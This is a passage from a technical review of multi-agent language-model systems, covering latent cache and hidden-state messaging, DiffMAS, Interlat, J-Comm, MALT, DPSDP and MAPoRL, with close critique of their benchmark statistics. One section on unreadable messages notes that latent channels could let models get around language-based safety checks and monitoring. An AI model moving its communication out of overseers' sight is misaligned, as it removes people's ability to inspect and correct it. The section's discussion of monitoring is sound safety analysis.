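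*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 such systems and sorts them by what they send. Some send embeddings, as with soft tokens. Others send hidden states, the vectors that a layer outputs at each position. A third group sends the key-value cache, which stores two vectors, a key and a value, that each layer computes for every token and uses to process later tokens. A second copy of the same model that receives the cache can continue as if it had processed the sender's context itself. Hidden states and caches are smooth functions of the weights, so gradients can pass through them.

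Liu estimates that one token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the raw size of a hidden state is more than 40,000 bits. This comparison overstates the advantage of latent messages, since a text message can have many tokens and most of a hidden state's bits may be useless to the receiver. Liu also notes that a richer representation isn't necessarily more useful.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LatentMAS, which passes caches between roles instead of text and requires no training. In its sequential version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver are copies of one model. Each of the first three runs for up to 80 steps. At each step, a fixed linear map makes the model's last hidden state resemble an ordinary embedding, and the result becomes its next input. Each role then passes its cache to the next, and only the solver writes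 text. Zou and colleagues report accuracy up to 14.6% higher than their baselines, 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens, and runs at least four times as fast.

To test whether the later roles use what the earlier ones worked out, Cheng and colleagues gave the solver the cache from a different problem. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 93.68% with either cache. On medical exam questions, it scored 75.2% with the right cache and 74.8% with the wrong one. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered the medical score by 14.7 points, so the solver needs some well-formed cache, but it hardly matters which problem the cache came from. In seven tests on three sizes of Qwen3, the researchers could bound the effect of swapping caches within 2.8 points, the average gain that LatentMAS reports over text.

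The channel can carry information that the receiver lacks. When only the sender saw a list of invented facts that the receiver needed, accuracy was 100% with the right cache and 23% to 25% with an irrelevant one. On standard benchmarks, by contrast, every role reads the whole question, so the solver can do without the others. This fits the data processing argument about prompted teams. A message could still save its reader work, but the untrained caches saved very little in these tests.

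### DiffMAS: training through the cache

In *Learning to Communicate*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built DiffMAS to train this channel. It uses the same four roles, run on one frozen base model with a small LoRA adapter. The planner, critic and refiner take turns reading the question and the cache so far, running a fixed number of latent steps, and appending the new keys and values. The solver then reads the accumulated cache and predicts a reference solution token by token, and the only loss is the SFT loss on that solution. Because training uses no reward and no sampling between roles, gradients can in principle flow from the solver's error back to how the planner encoded its plan.

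Roles append to the message, rather than rewrite one of fixed size, for a theoretical reason. If each role overwrote the message and scaled small changes by at most a factor $\rho<1$, the gradient reaching role $j$ of $K$ would be at most $\rho^{K-j}$ times the gradient at the end. With $\rho=0.5$ and four roles, the planner would get at most an eighth of it. When roles append, the solver receives every role's segment directly, so this factor disappears. Yu and colleagues' result for appending is only an upper limit on the gradient's size. It rules out one cause of a vanishing signal, but it doesn't establish their inference that all roles get comparably accessible gradients, because it doesn't show that a useful signal arrives.

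The training sets are small. For mathematics and science, Yu and colleagues trained for one pass on 210 problems from a standard mathematics dataset, 30 from each of seven subjects. For code, they trained for ten passes on 50 problems. For commonsense questions, they used 700 examples with reasoning written by a Gemini model and filtered for correct answers. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B, in percent. "Fine-tuned text" is a control in which the roles exchange ordinary text and the model has been trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same data with the same settings.

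| Benchmark | Single model | Text roles | LatentMAS | Fine-tuned text | DiffMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 39.9 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 53.5 | 60.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 83.6 | 84.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 | 85.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 74.5 | 80.7 | 80.7 | – | 81.5 |
| MBPP+ | 64.8 | 69.5 | 74.6 | – | 74.8 |

DiffMAS's headline result is 76.7% on AIME 2024, up from 50.0% for the single model. The test has only 30 problems, so this is a rise from 15 correct answers to 23, and a score near 77% has a standard error of almost 8 points. The 76.7% is also the best score from several settings tried on the same test. DiffMAS scored 76.7% with 10 latent steps per role, 63.3% with 40, 73.3% with 100, 66.7% with 150 and 63.3% with 200. Yu and colleagues conclude that short messages suffice and that longer ones add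 noise. But the score falls by four problems, rises by three and falls again, which looks at least as much like chance. The average over these five settings is 68.7%, still well above the single model.

More importantly, the fine-tuned text version reached the same 76.7%, so this test gives no evidence that the latent channel contributed. It is also puzzling that so little training produced a gain. Each update pooled at least 64 examples, so one pass over 210 problems allows about four updates. That is very little training for learning either mathematics or a new way to communicate, and the gain may partly reflect a change in how the model formats or paces its answers.

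The evidence for learned communication comes from the other benchmarks, where DiffMAS beat fine-tuned text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, it scored 60.1% against 53.5%, a difference of 13 questions, or about 1.3 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent. On AIME 2025, it led by two problems. Its 4.6-point lead on OpenBookQA, which has 1,000 elementary science questions, is too large to attribute to chance. But DiffMAS only matched the untrained LatentMAS there, while fine-tuning lowered the text roles' score from 84.2% to 81.2%. On the two coding tests, training improved on LatentMAS by less than one point.

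The control with fine-tuned text is also limited to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose gain was unusually large. It gained 20.2 points over the single model on GPQA-Diamond, while four other models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, gained between 4.0 and 4.5.

That control also differs from DiffMAS in two ways. Its roles communicate in text, and its model was trained to solve problems alone, without seeing a plan or a critique. If DiffMAS is better, the reason could be the smooth channel or just practice at working in the pipeline, which text roles could get too. In another comparison, where each role produced its cache independently and the pieces were joined afterwards, SFT reached only 48.4% on GPQA-Diamond and 60.0% on AIME 2024. So it seems to matter that each role builds on the previous one's cache, but this doesn't show that gradients between roles matter.

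It is unclear whether gradients cross between the roles in DiffMAS. According to the caption of the paper's first figure, the upstream roles build the cache "without gradient updates", and backpropagation updates only the final agent's adapter. But the method section describes gradients running through all stages, and according to the appendix, they "propagate through the latent communication pathway" and change how the upstream roles encode information. The appendix doesn't explain the caption. If the caption is right, DiffMAS trains the solver to read the other roles' messages without training those roles to write them. With one shared adapter, the other roles would still change as a side effect, but not in response to how the solver used their messages. The paper lacks a comparison of the same system with and without the gradient cut where each role's cache begins.

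### Interlat and J-Comm

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a method in which a gradient does cross from one model to another. A sender writes a plan for a simulated household task, and an actor receives the last-layer hidden states behind that plan through a small trained adapter. Du and colleagues first train the actor to imitate correct actions, with a bonus for predicting differently when the message comes from another task. The bonus discourages the actor from ignoring messages. They then freeze the actor and train a sender to compress its message into 8 to 128 vectors. The sender's losses depend on how the frozen actor responds, so the gradient has to pass through the actor to reach the sender.

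With Qwen2.5-7B and uncompressed messages, the actor completed 70.5% of tasks in familiar settings. It completed 61.4% with a message from the wrong task and 62.1% with no message, so here the content did matter. An actor fine-tuned on written plans completed 67.1%, and in unfamiliar settings it trailed by half a point. Compared with simply truncating messages, compression training raised success from 64.6% to 68.1% with 128 vectors and from 64.0% to 66.4% with 8. These gains are modest compared with run-to-run deviations of one to two points. When the researchers removed the loss on the actor's correct actions and kept the two losses that make short messages act like full ones, success fell to 65.7% in familiar settings and rose slightly in unfamiliar ones. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from copying the effect of the long message, and less from learning what helps with the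 task.

The channel was also hard to learn. Training began with mixtures of ordinary token embeddings and hidden states. Success dropped to 33.1% without this gradual start and to 4.1% without the adapter.

*J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and trains neither model. It translates each of the sender's latent steps into a mixture of the receiver's own token embeddings and a short list of tokens, with strengths, that summarises an intermediate state. Since only token identities and numbers are passed between the models, they can differ in size. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 sending to a 4-billion-parameter one, GPQA-Diamond accuracy was 54.6%, against 46.0% when the sender wrote its plan in text. But the latent sender could take up to 32,768 steps, while the text sender was limited to 4,096 tokens on that benchmark, so extra computation may explain some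 of the difference. Wang and colleagues also connected Qwen to a Llama model with a different vocabulary by matching tokens that spell the same string and splitting the rest into pieces. This gave 75 correct answers out of 198, compared with 73 for text.

Latent messages also complicate reinforcement learning. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) points out that feeding hidden states back into a model is deterministic. Without sampling, the score-function estimator can't be used, because there are no alternative attempts to compare and no probabilities to raise or lower. Adding Gumbel noise can restore both, and *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses it to apply GRPO to soft tokens within a single model.

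### Messages that people can't read

A text pipeline leaves a record, so in the example of Billy's sodas anyone can see where the untrained verifier went wrong. When models pass a cache instead, a reader sees only the solver's output. Yu and colleagues print a case in which LatentMAS received a question about rectangular boxes inside a sphere and began to solve one about a tetrahedron. They attribute such drift to models that never learned to interpret injected caches. However, the tetrahedron comes from another problem in the same competition, so the software may have mixed up the two problems' caches. In a text system, reading the messages would show whether that had happened.

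J-Comm's token lists make part of the message readable. For a medical question about a protein that regulates cell death, the list included the technical term "apoptosis" at 68 of 400 positions, although neither the question nor the answer options contained the word. But the receiver also answered correctly with a list taken from a different question, so the readable part of the message didn't produce the answer in this case.

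Du and colleagues acknowledge that unreadable messages complicate debugging and monitoring, and that models could use them to get around safety checks that inspect language. Latent messages also require access to a model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. And a program can test code only if some role writes it down. Liu suggests hybrid systems that send a short readable statement along with the latent message, but someone would still have to establish that the two agree. A cryptographic signature can show that nobody altered the latent message, but not that its meaning matches the text.

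## Training three roles from a tree of sampled attempts

MALT's roles exchange messages as text, so gradients can't pass between them. Instead, MALT samples several continuations of each message, counts how many end in a correct answer, and uses the counts to choose which outputs each role is trained to imitate or avoid. Motwani and colleagues released the method in December 2024, presented it at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling and revised the paper that October. A month before the first release, *ACC-Collab* (2024) had used DPO to train two roles, an actor and a critic, to reach accurate final answers, whereas MALT trains three roles on data from a tree of sampled attempts.

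### From one question to 27 graded rollouts

The three roles start as the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with its own prompt. For each training question, the generator writes three drafts, the verifier writes three critiques of each draft, and the refiner writes three final versions for each critique. This produces 27 complete rollouts with 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 model calls, whereas running them separately would take 81.

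The tree also puts comparable texts side by side. Three critiques of the same draft have exactly the same input, as DPO requires.

Each of the 27 final answers gets a grade of 1 or 0, which is the value of the refinement. The value of a critique $v$ is the average over its three refinements, and the value of a draft $g$ is the average over its three critiques:

$$\mathcal V(v)=\frac13\sum_{r}\mathcal V(r),\qquad \mathcal V(g)=\frac13\sum_{v}\mathcal V(v)$$

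A text with a value above 0.5 counts as good, and any other text counts as bad. Suppose one draft leads to these results:

| Critique | Grades of its refinements | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | good |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | good |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | bad |

The draft's value is (1 + 0.67 + 0)/3 = 0.56, so it is labeled good, but one more failure among the nine refinements would have made the label bad. The label doesn't depend on whether the draft's own answer is correct, so a wrong draft can be labeled good if the later roles usually repair it.

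If every good text is matched with every bad text that has the same input, this part of the tree gives four preference pairs:

- For the verifier, critique A over critique C, and critique B over critique C.
- For the refiner, each of the two correct refinements of critique B over the incorrect one.

A and B don't form a pair because the threshold treats 1 and 0.67 the same. The refinements of A were all correct and those of C were all incorrect, so neither group has both a correct and an incorrect refinement to pair. A correct refinement of A can't be paired with an incorrect refinement of C because the refiner read different critiques.

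Training then has two stages. First, each role gets its own LoRA adapter and learns by SFT from its good texts, which in this example are one draft, two critiques and five refinements. The verifier and the refiner then continue with DPO on their pairs. The generator skips DPO because it lowered the generator's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 52.25% to 51.25%. Motwani and colleagues suspect this happened because Meta had already used DPO on similar data when it made the Llama model, though a one-point drop could also be chance.

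Each role ends up with roughly 2,000 to 6,000 labelled pairs per benchmark, which is few for a benchmark with more than 7,000 training questions. One likely reason is the low sampling temperature of 0.3, which makes sibling texts similar and leaves many groups without a contrast.

### What the averages measure

MALT's averaging step estimates how well the draft does with the verifier and refiner as they are, which is usually called policy evaluation. Motwani and colleagues call it value iteration, but value iteration is a different algorithm that gives each state the value of its best next action. In the example, it would give the draft a value of 1, because critique A is worth 1. Averaging is more cautious, because if the method took the maximum at each step, one lucky refinement out of nine would make a bad draft look perfect.

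Three samples still give only a rough estimate. If a critique leads to a correct answer with probability $p$, the chance that at least two of its three refinements are correct is $3p^2-2p^3$. A critique with $p=0.6$ gets a good label 65% of the time, and one with $p=0.4$ gets it 35% of the time. When the two are compared, they form a correctly ordered pair in 42% of cases, a reversed pair in 12%, and no pair otherwise. Almost a quarter of the pairs formed from them would teach the wrong preference. Such mistakes are rarer when the critiques' values of $p$ are further apart.

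The paper's theoretical section bounds this error with Hoeffding's inequality. For a draft with nine refinements below it, the chance that the measured value is off by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-18\epsilon^2}$. At 95% confidence, this gives an error margin of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Covering all the drafts for 7,500 questions at once raises the margin to 0.87, so the bound guarantees almost nothing with three samples per role. The bound also assumes that the nine refinements are independent, although each group of three shares a critique.

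The fixed threshold also ignores how hard a question is. If most drafts on a hard question succeed once in nine tries, a draft that succeeds four times is clearly better but still counts as bad. GRPO's group baseline would favour it. According to Motwani and colleagues, a lower threshold would supply more but noisier examples, and a higher threshold would do the opposite. They suggest raising the threshold gradually from 0.5 towards 1 when repeating the procedure over several rounds.

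They also argue that DPO on these labels leads to the optimal policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat Q(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\hat Q$ is 1 for a good text and 0 for a bad one. With their setting of $\beta=0.2$, a good text would become $e^5\approx148$ times more likely relative to a bad one. But this result assumes noisy comparisons, in which the good text wins with probability $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$. In MALT's data the good text always wins. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two texts widens, so it has no finite optimum, and the result depends on when training stops.

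### Values measured with untrained partners

MALT collects all its data before training any role. A refinement's grade can't go out of date, because no later role acts on it. But the value of a critique depends on what the refiner does with it, and the value of a draft depends on both later roles, so these values can go out of date as the later roles change.

Suppose critique C correctly identified the error, but so briefly that the untrained refiner failed three times to use it. The verifier then learns to avoid such critiques, even if the trained refiner could have used them. The refiner also faces the usual problem of unfamiliar inputs in offline training, because it has to read critiques that the old verifier might never have written.

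Another difficulty is that each role trains separately on data from the joint system. Motwani and colleagues argue that the roles' updates should improve the system approximately monotonically. This holds most clearly when only one role changes. For example, a question might ask for dollars when the generator always answers in cents. The system improves equally whether the generator or the refiner learns to convert. If both learn at the same time, the refiner may convert an answer that is already in dollars. It could notice this by reading the draft, but all its training drafts were in cents.

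An obvious remedy is to train the refiner first, measure the critiques again with the new refiner, train the verifier, and then train the generator. This takes more sampling, and MALT doesn't do it.

### Results on three benchmarks

Motwani and colleagues trained and tested separate systems on MATH, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), and CommonsenseQA (CSQA, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). One of their controls is STaR, a 2022 method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful solutions. They applied it to the same sampled data, so it amounts to MALT's first stage without the preference pairs. The scores are percentages with standard deviations over four runs, and "vote" means a majority vote over three passes through the system.

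| System | MATH | CSQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 49.50 ± 2.06 | 74.50 ± 3.35 | 84.25 ± 2.28 |
| Single model, vote | 52.50 ± 2.50 | 75.75 ± 5.49 | 86.75 ± 2.38 |
| Untrained roles | 51.75 ± 3.56 | 77.50 ± 5.17 | 84.75 ± 2.86 |
| Untrained roles, vote | 53.50 ± 2.87 | 79.00 ± 2.55 | 87.00 ± 4.00 |
| STaR single model, vote | 54.00 ± 2.73 | 78.75 ± 4.26 | 84.75 ± 2.68 |
| STaR roles, vote | 53.75 ± 2.68 | 76.00 ± 1.73 | 86.75 ± 2.28 |
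| MALT | 52.25 ± 1.79 | 77.50 ± 1.12 | 83.50 ± 2.18 |
| MALT, vote | 57.25 ± 1.48 | 81.50 ± 2.29 | 90.50 ± 2.06 |

The abstract reports relative improvements of 15.66% on MATH, 9.40% on CSQA and 7.42% on GSM8K, which are gains of 7.75, 7.00 and 6.25 percentage points. In this comparison, MALT used voting and made nine model calls per question, while the single-model baseline made one.

Comparing MALT with the untrained roles under the same voting isolates the effect of training. MALT leads by 3.75 points on MATH, 2.5 on CSQA and 3.5 on GSM8K. A debate among three agents over three rounds, which also takes nine calls, did worse than MALT on all three benchmarks, with 52.00%, 71.25% and 86.75%. The single models voted over only three answers, so the table has no single-model result with nine calls.

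The tests are also small, because Motwani and colleagues saved computation by evaluating each system on random subsets of the test questions. The Llama averages are all multiples of 0.25, which would be consistent with four runs of 100 questions each. If that was the design, the lead on MATH amounts to 15 answers out of 400. Judging by the spread between runs, that lead is about 2 standard errors, and the leads on CSQA and GSM8K are about 1.3 standard errors each. A lead on all three benchmarks makes a real improvement likely, but its size is uncertain.

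Without voting, the improvement disappears. MALT scores 52.25%, 77.50% and 83.50% in a single rollout, while the untrained roles score 51.75%, 77.50% and 84.75%. This weakens the case for the method, because its training data reward success in a single rollout.

MALT gains 4 to 7 points from voting, while the untrained roles gain about 2. Motwani and colleagues explain that MALT solves some questions that no baseline solves but occasionally hallucinates, and that voting filters out the hallucinations. The GSM8K figures fit this explanation. If the system had the same 83.5% chance of answering every question correctly, at least two of three passes would be correct 92.7% of the time, which is not far above the actual 90.5%. Many of the trained system's errors therefore seem to be random rather than repeated failures on the same questions. But users have to run nine calls to see a benefit from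 MALT.

With SFT alone (the STaR rows), the three-role system with voting scored about the same as its untrained version on MATH and GSM8K and 3 points lower on CSQA. Adding DPO for the verifier and the refiner raised the scores by 3.5 points on MATH, 5.5 on GSM8K and 3.75 on CSQA. These tests are small, but they suggest that the improvement comes from learning which outputs to avoid.

### Removing or untraining one role

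Motwani and colleagues replaced each trained role with its untrained version. In other tests, they left out a role. All these systems used voting.

| System | MATH | CSQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All roles untrained | 53.50 | 79.00 | 87.00 |
| Only the generator untrained | 54.25 | 78.75 | 87.00 |
| Only the verifier untrained | 54.50 | 76.75 | 85.75 |
| Only the refiner untrained | 55.25 | 75.50 | 86.25 |
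| All roles trained | 57.25 | 81.50 | 90.50 |
| Trained generator alone | 54.00 | 78.75 | 84.75 |
| Trained generator and verifier | 55.75 | 78.00 | 88.75 |
| Trained generator and refiner | 54.75 | 76.25 | 84.75 |

On CSQA and GSM8K, a system with two trained roles does no better than one with none, and the whole gain appears only when all three are trained. This pattern is more extreme than the researchers' conclusion that every role benefits from training. It could arise because the roles adapted to one another. A lucky score for the fully trained system could also explain it, because every comparison in the upper part of the table depends on that score.

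The generator's results on GSM8K are the most interesting evidence for adaptation. With voting, the trained generator alone scores 84.75%, 2 points below the untrained model, yet the complete system scores 3.5 points higher with the trained generator than with the untrained one. SFT may have taught the generator to write drafts that are slightly less accurate but easier for the other roles to repair, as the labelling rule would encourage, but the differences are too small to establish this.

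The systems with a role removed make fewer calls, so comparing them with the full system doesn't isolate the value of the role. The pair without a verifier is at a further disadvantage because its refiner receives an empty critique, which did not occur in its training.

### A harder test and a smaller model

MALT's largest gain over the untrained roles on Llama came on GSM-Symbolic P1, a test it hadn't trained on. The test rebuilds GSM8K problems from templates with new names and numbers, and adds a clause that makes each one harder. The system trained on GSM8K scored 84.75 ± 3.30%, compared with 75.25 ± 2.38% for the untrained roles with voting and 76.75 ± 4.60% for STaR. Its 9.5-point lead over the untrained roles is about 4 standard errors. Llama-3.1-70B, a model almost nine times as large, scored 88.25%. The problems closely resemble the training set, so the result shows that the gain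 holds when the wording changes and the problems get somewhat harder, but not that MALT's roles can transfer to a new kind of task.

Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Base, a small model without instruction training, improved more on GSM8K than Llama did. MALT raised its score from 61.75% to 74.50%, while the untrained roles with voting reached 62.25%. Here the gain didn't depend on voting, because a single pass through MALT scored 71.00%, against 60.50% for the untrained roles. But DPO for the generator alone reached 68.75%, so more than half of the improvement over the untrained single model doesn't require a trained verifier or refiner.

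### DPSDP: an actor and a critic over several turns

Yuan and Xie (2025) introduce DPSDP (direct policy search by dynamic programming) in *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*. They describe MALT as the most closely related work. DPSDP uses two models for three jobs. An actor writes the first answer and all revisions, and a critic comments on each answer. Both models receive only the latest answer, not the whole history, so the system can train on a single revision and then run for any number of turns.

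Before preference learning, both models go through SFT on 381,000 examples of feedback and revised answers from two larger models, Mistral-Large and Llama-3.3-70B. MALT does not use larger models as teachers. With the 8-billion-parameter model Ministral, five turns of DPSDP scored 63.2% on MATH 500, a standard set of 500 MATH problems, but only 53.8% without the SFT stage.

To collect data, the system writes one answer, one critique and one revision, then returns to each of these three steps and samples eight alternatives from the same input. It scores first answers and revisions by their own correctness, and a critique by the correctness of a revision based on it. MALT instead scores a first answer by the results of the later steps. Each step yields at most one preference pair, and DPO trains the actor and the critic separately.

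These are the results on MATH 500, in percent. "Five turns" is a vote over the first answer and four successive revisions. A question counts as solved only if at least three of the five answers are correct.

| Model | First answer, SFT | Five turns, SFT | First answer, DPSDP | Five turns, DPSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.2 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4 | 53.4 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
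| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.0 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 62.0 |

Preference learning therefore adds 6.0, 5.0 and 1.6 points to the five-turn score. Revising helps less on problems from other sources. On OlympiadBench, Ministral's accuracy rose from 25.8% on the first answer to 27.0% after five turns.

Voting over five independent first answers scored 59.2% with Ministral and 55.2% with Llama, 4.0 and 3.2 points below the five turns. Yuan and Xie conclude that most of the gain comes from correcting errors rather than voting. The comparison somewhat favours the five turns, because they also include four calls to the critic. The rule that three of five answers must be correct is also probably harder for independent answers to meet, because they are less likely to repeat one another. On GSM8K, the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other.

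Most of the correction happens in the first revision, where 7.8% of Ministral's answers changed from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. The next three revisions together added only 1.2 points. In Yuan and Xie's figures, new errors outnumber repairs at four of the last five turns, although they write that repairs consistently outnumber new errors. The first revision fixes 19% of wrong answers and spoils 7% of right ones. By the revision formula, a revision with these rates would help any generator that is right less than about 73% of the time.

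Having the critic write explanations made only a small difference to accuracy. Yuan and Xie trained another critic that only estimates whether an answer is correct and sends the actor one of two fixed messages. With Ministral, accuracy on MATH 500 was 62.0% with fixed messages and 63.2% with written explanations, but on GSM8K the fixed messages did better, 90.4% to 89.1%. With Llama, written explanations had a larger advantage on MATH 500, 58.4% to 56.2%.

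Using one set of weights for both jobs lowered the five-turn score on MATH 500 from 63.2% to 59.6% with Ministral and from 58.4% to 54.8% with Llama, but the shared Ministral model scored 1.3 points higher on GSM8K. Yuan and Xie call this version "single-agent", but it still answers, criticises and revises, so the comparison tests the effect of sharing weights rather than of removing the roles.

### Does the tree matter, and do stale values?

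DPSDP's experiments address two questions that MALT's leave open. One is whether branching from a shared point helps. When Yuan and Xie sampled eight complete rollouts instead, the five-turn score on MATH 500 fell by 1.6 points with Ministral and 0.8 with Llama, or eight and four problems. Scores on GSM8K barely changed. Branching may help, but preference learning works without it.

The other is whether values should come from trained partners. In its ideal form, DPSDP works backwards in the way described above, and Yuan and Xie prove that its success falls short of the best policy's by at most the order of

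$$H\sqrt{C_S\,C_A\,\varepsilon}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the error in fitting the preferences. $C_S$ measures how much more often the best policy reaches some situation than the starting model does, and $C_A$ measures how far a policy's choice of texts can depart from the starting model's. If the starting model almost never writes a useful critique, these numbers are huge and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. MALT's theory has the same weakness because it assumes that the untrained model already writes good texts with some minimum probability.

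The version of DPSDP that produced the results above measures critiques with the starting actor and trains everything in one step, so its values go stale just as MALT's do. To see how this affects accuracy, Yuan and Xie also trained a Llama system backwards on a smaller dataset. It scored 54.2% over five turns, compared with 55.2% for the one-step version, even though the backward version used three times as many problems. The gap is only five test problems, but there is no sign that fresher values help. Any benefit may have been too small to detect because training the revisions seems to have changed the actor very little. A refiner that learned much more would make the old values less reliable.

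### Reuse since 2024

No independent group seems to have published a replication of MALT's results. Zhang's May 2026 survey lists a gain of 14.14% for the method, which is the relative improvement on MATH reported in the first version of the MALT paper. Later papers mostly cite MALT as earlier work.

*Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (2026), however, uses averaging again. In its method, TreeMem, one role builds a memory from a long history, another summarises it, and a third answers questions. TreeMem grades only the final answers and gives each earlier text the average reward of the branches below it, as MALT does. It also penalises long memories so that the builder doesn't simply copy the history.

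Offline training has performed worse than online training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that, in work on single models, collecting new preference pairs with the updated model at every round gave much stronger results than standard offline DPO. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites a comparison in which online and semi-online training consistently beat purely offline training, on tasks with and without checkable answers. Motwani and colleagues, and Yuan and Xie, propose online versions of their methods as a next step, and *MarsRL* (2025) trains a solver, a verifier and a corrector online.

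## Training all roles online on a shared reward

MALT and DPSDP collect their training data once, so the data show how the roles worked together before preference training changed them. Online training collects new data after every update. Each pass through the loop has four steps:

1. The current roles run the whole workflow several times on each question in a batch.
2. A rule or a scoring model grades the rollouts.
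3. Training makes each role's texts more likely if their rollouts scored well and less likely if they scored badly.
4. The system discards the rollouts, because the updated roles would write different texts, and takes the next batch.

One set of rollouts can train every role because the score-function estimator needs only the reward and the probability that each role assigned to its own text.

### A moving target

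For any one role, the other roles are part of the environment, and every update changes them. The earlier example of dollars and cents shows the difficulty. Suppose an answer is correct only if exactly one of two roles converts it to dollars. The generator converts with probability $x$, and the refiner converts with probability $y$ without checking whether the generator already has. The team's success rate is

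$$J=x(1-y)+y(1-x).$$

At $x=y=0.1$, the team succeeds 18% of the time. If one role raised its probability to 0.9 while the other stayed at 0.1, success would rise to 82%, but if both did so at once, it would stay at 18%. Each role's data correctly showed that converting more often would help, but only if its partner kept behaving as it did when the data was collected.

Small steps and fresh data reduce this problem. Because the roles share one reward, their gradients together form the gradient of $J$, so a small enough step by both increases $J$. For example, moving both probabilities from 0.1 to 0.2 raises success from 18% to 32%. When both are 0.5, both gradients are zero, but sampling noise will push one probability slightly above the other. If the generator reaches 0.55, the refiner does better by converting less, and the probabilities move apart until only one role converts, so training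 can produce a division of labour that nobody specified.

As one role improves, behaviour that training reinforced in another role can also become harmful. A refiner that fixes 20% of wrong drafts and spoils 5% of correct ones raises the score only while the generator is right less than 80% of the time. Above that, the same behaviour lowers the score, and training has to undo it.

### Why plain GRPO fits badly

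GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, but in a team, only the first text in each rollout is written from the same prompt. The verifier's prompt contains a draft, which differs between rollouts, and later prompts contain everything written so far.

The hypothetical pipeline from earlier, which succeeded 55% of the time with a verifier that caught 20% of errors, illustrates the problem. The table shows the verifier's average advantage under two baselines, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

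| What the verifier did | Success rate | Against all rollouts | Against rollouts with the same draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved a correct draft | 0.90 | +0.35 | 0 |
| Caught an error | 0.80 | +0.25 | +0.60 |
| Missed an error | 0.05 | −0.50 | −0.15 |

When the baseline is the average reward over all rollouts, a routine approval gets more credit than catching an error, because the verifier is credited for receiving a good draft. The gradient is still correct on average, since the baseline doesn't depend on the critique, but it is much noisier than necessary.

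Comparing only texts with identical prompts also fails if the system samples complete rollouts. After the first turn, almost every text has a unique prompt and so forms a group of one. Its score then equals the group's average, so its advantage is zero.

### MAPoRL: credit for later turns

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids groups by using a multi-agent form of PPO, the older method that needs a second network. For each agent and turn, a value network predicts the reward from the discussion so far, so the baseline depends on what that agent has read.

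Their agents debate. Each answers the question, reads all the answers, and revises its own, and a majority vote decides after the last turn. A separately trained model scores every answer by its estimated probability of being correct. (Park and colleagues call it a verifier, but it supplies the reward and takes no part in the discussion.) The reward for agent $a$ at turn $t$ is the expected value of

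$$\frac{V_{t,a}+\sum_{t'>t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,\bar V_{t'}}{\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}},$$

where $V_{t,a}$ is the score of the agent's own answer, $\bar V_{t'}$ is the average score of all agents at a later turn, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later turns. With two turns and $\gamma=1$, an answer that scores 0.3 and precedes answers that score 0.9 and 0.7 earns $(0.3+0.8)/2=0.55$. A wrong answer can thus earn a good reward if it helps the others.

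Freezing the partner would stop the target from moving, but Park and colleagues use a small game to argue that a fixed partner can teach an agent not to cooperate. Each of two agents either shares an exploratory idea, which pays $R_{\text{col}}$, or works alone, which pays the larger $R_{\text{ind}}$. Enough sharing brings a still larger reward $R_{\text{syn}}$ on the next turn. If the partner shares with probability $\pi$, sharing is the better choice when

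$$(R_{\text{syn}}-R_{\text{ind}})\,\pi\ \ge\ R_{\text{ind}}-R_{\text{col}}.$$

With payoffs of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, an agent learns to work alone if its partner shares less than half the time, while two agents that learn together can reach the better outcome. This argument depends on both agents having to share, because if one act of sharing were enough, a willing partner would make sharing less attractive. Park and colleagues set the threshold at one act, but their formula fits a game in which both must share.

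In the main experiments, they trained Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K and on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. They trained only the second and later turns, with two agents, and tested teams of three over three turns. Accuracy rose from turn to turn with trained agents but not with untrained ones. The improvement carried over to the task on which the agents had not trained:

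| Training task → test | Agents | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI → GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| | Trained | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| GSM8K → ANLI | Untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| | Trained | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

After three turns, the trained team leads the untrained team by 8.0 points on arithmetic and 3.9 on ANLI. But the untrained team gets worse in its last turn, and stopping it after two turns would cut these leads to 3.2 and 2.1 points.

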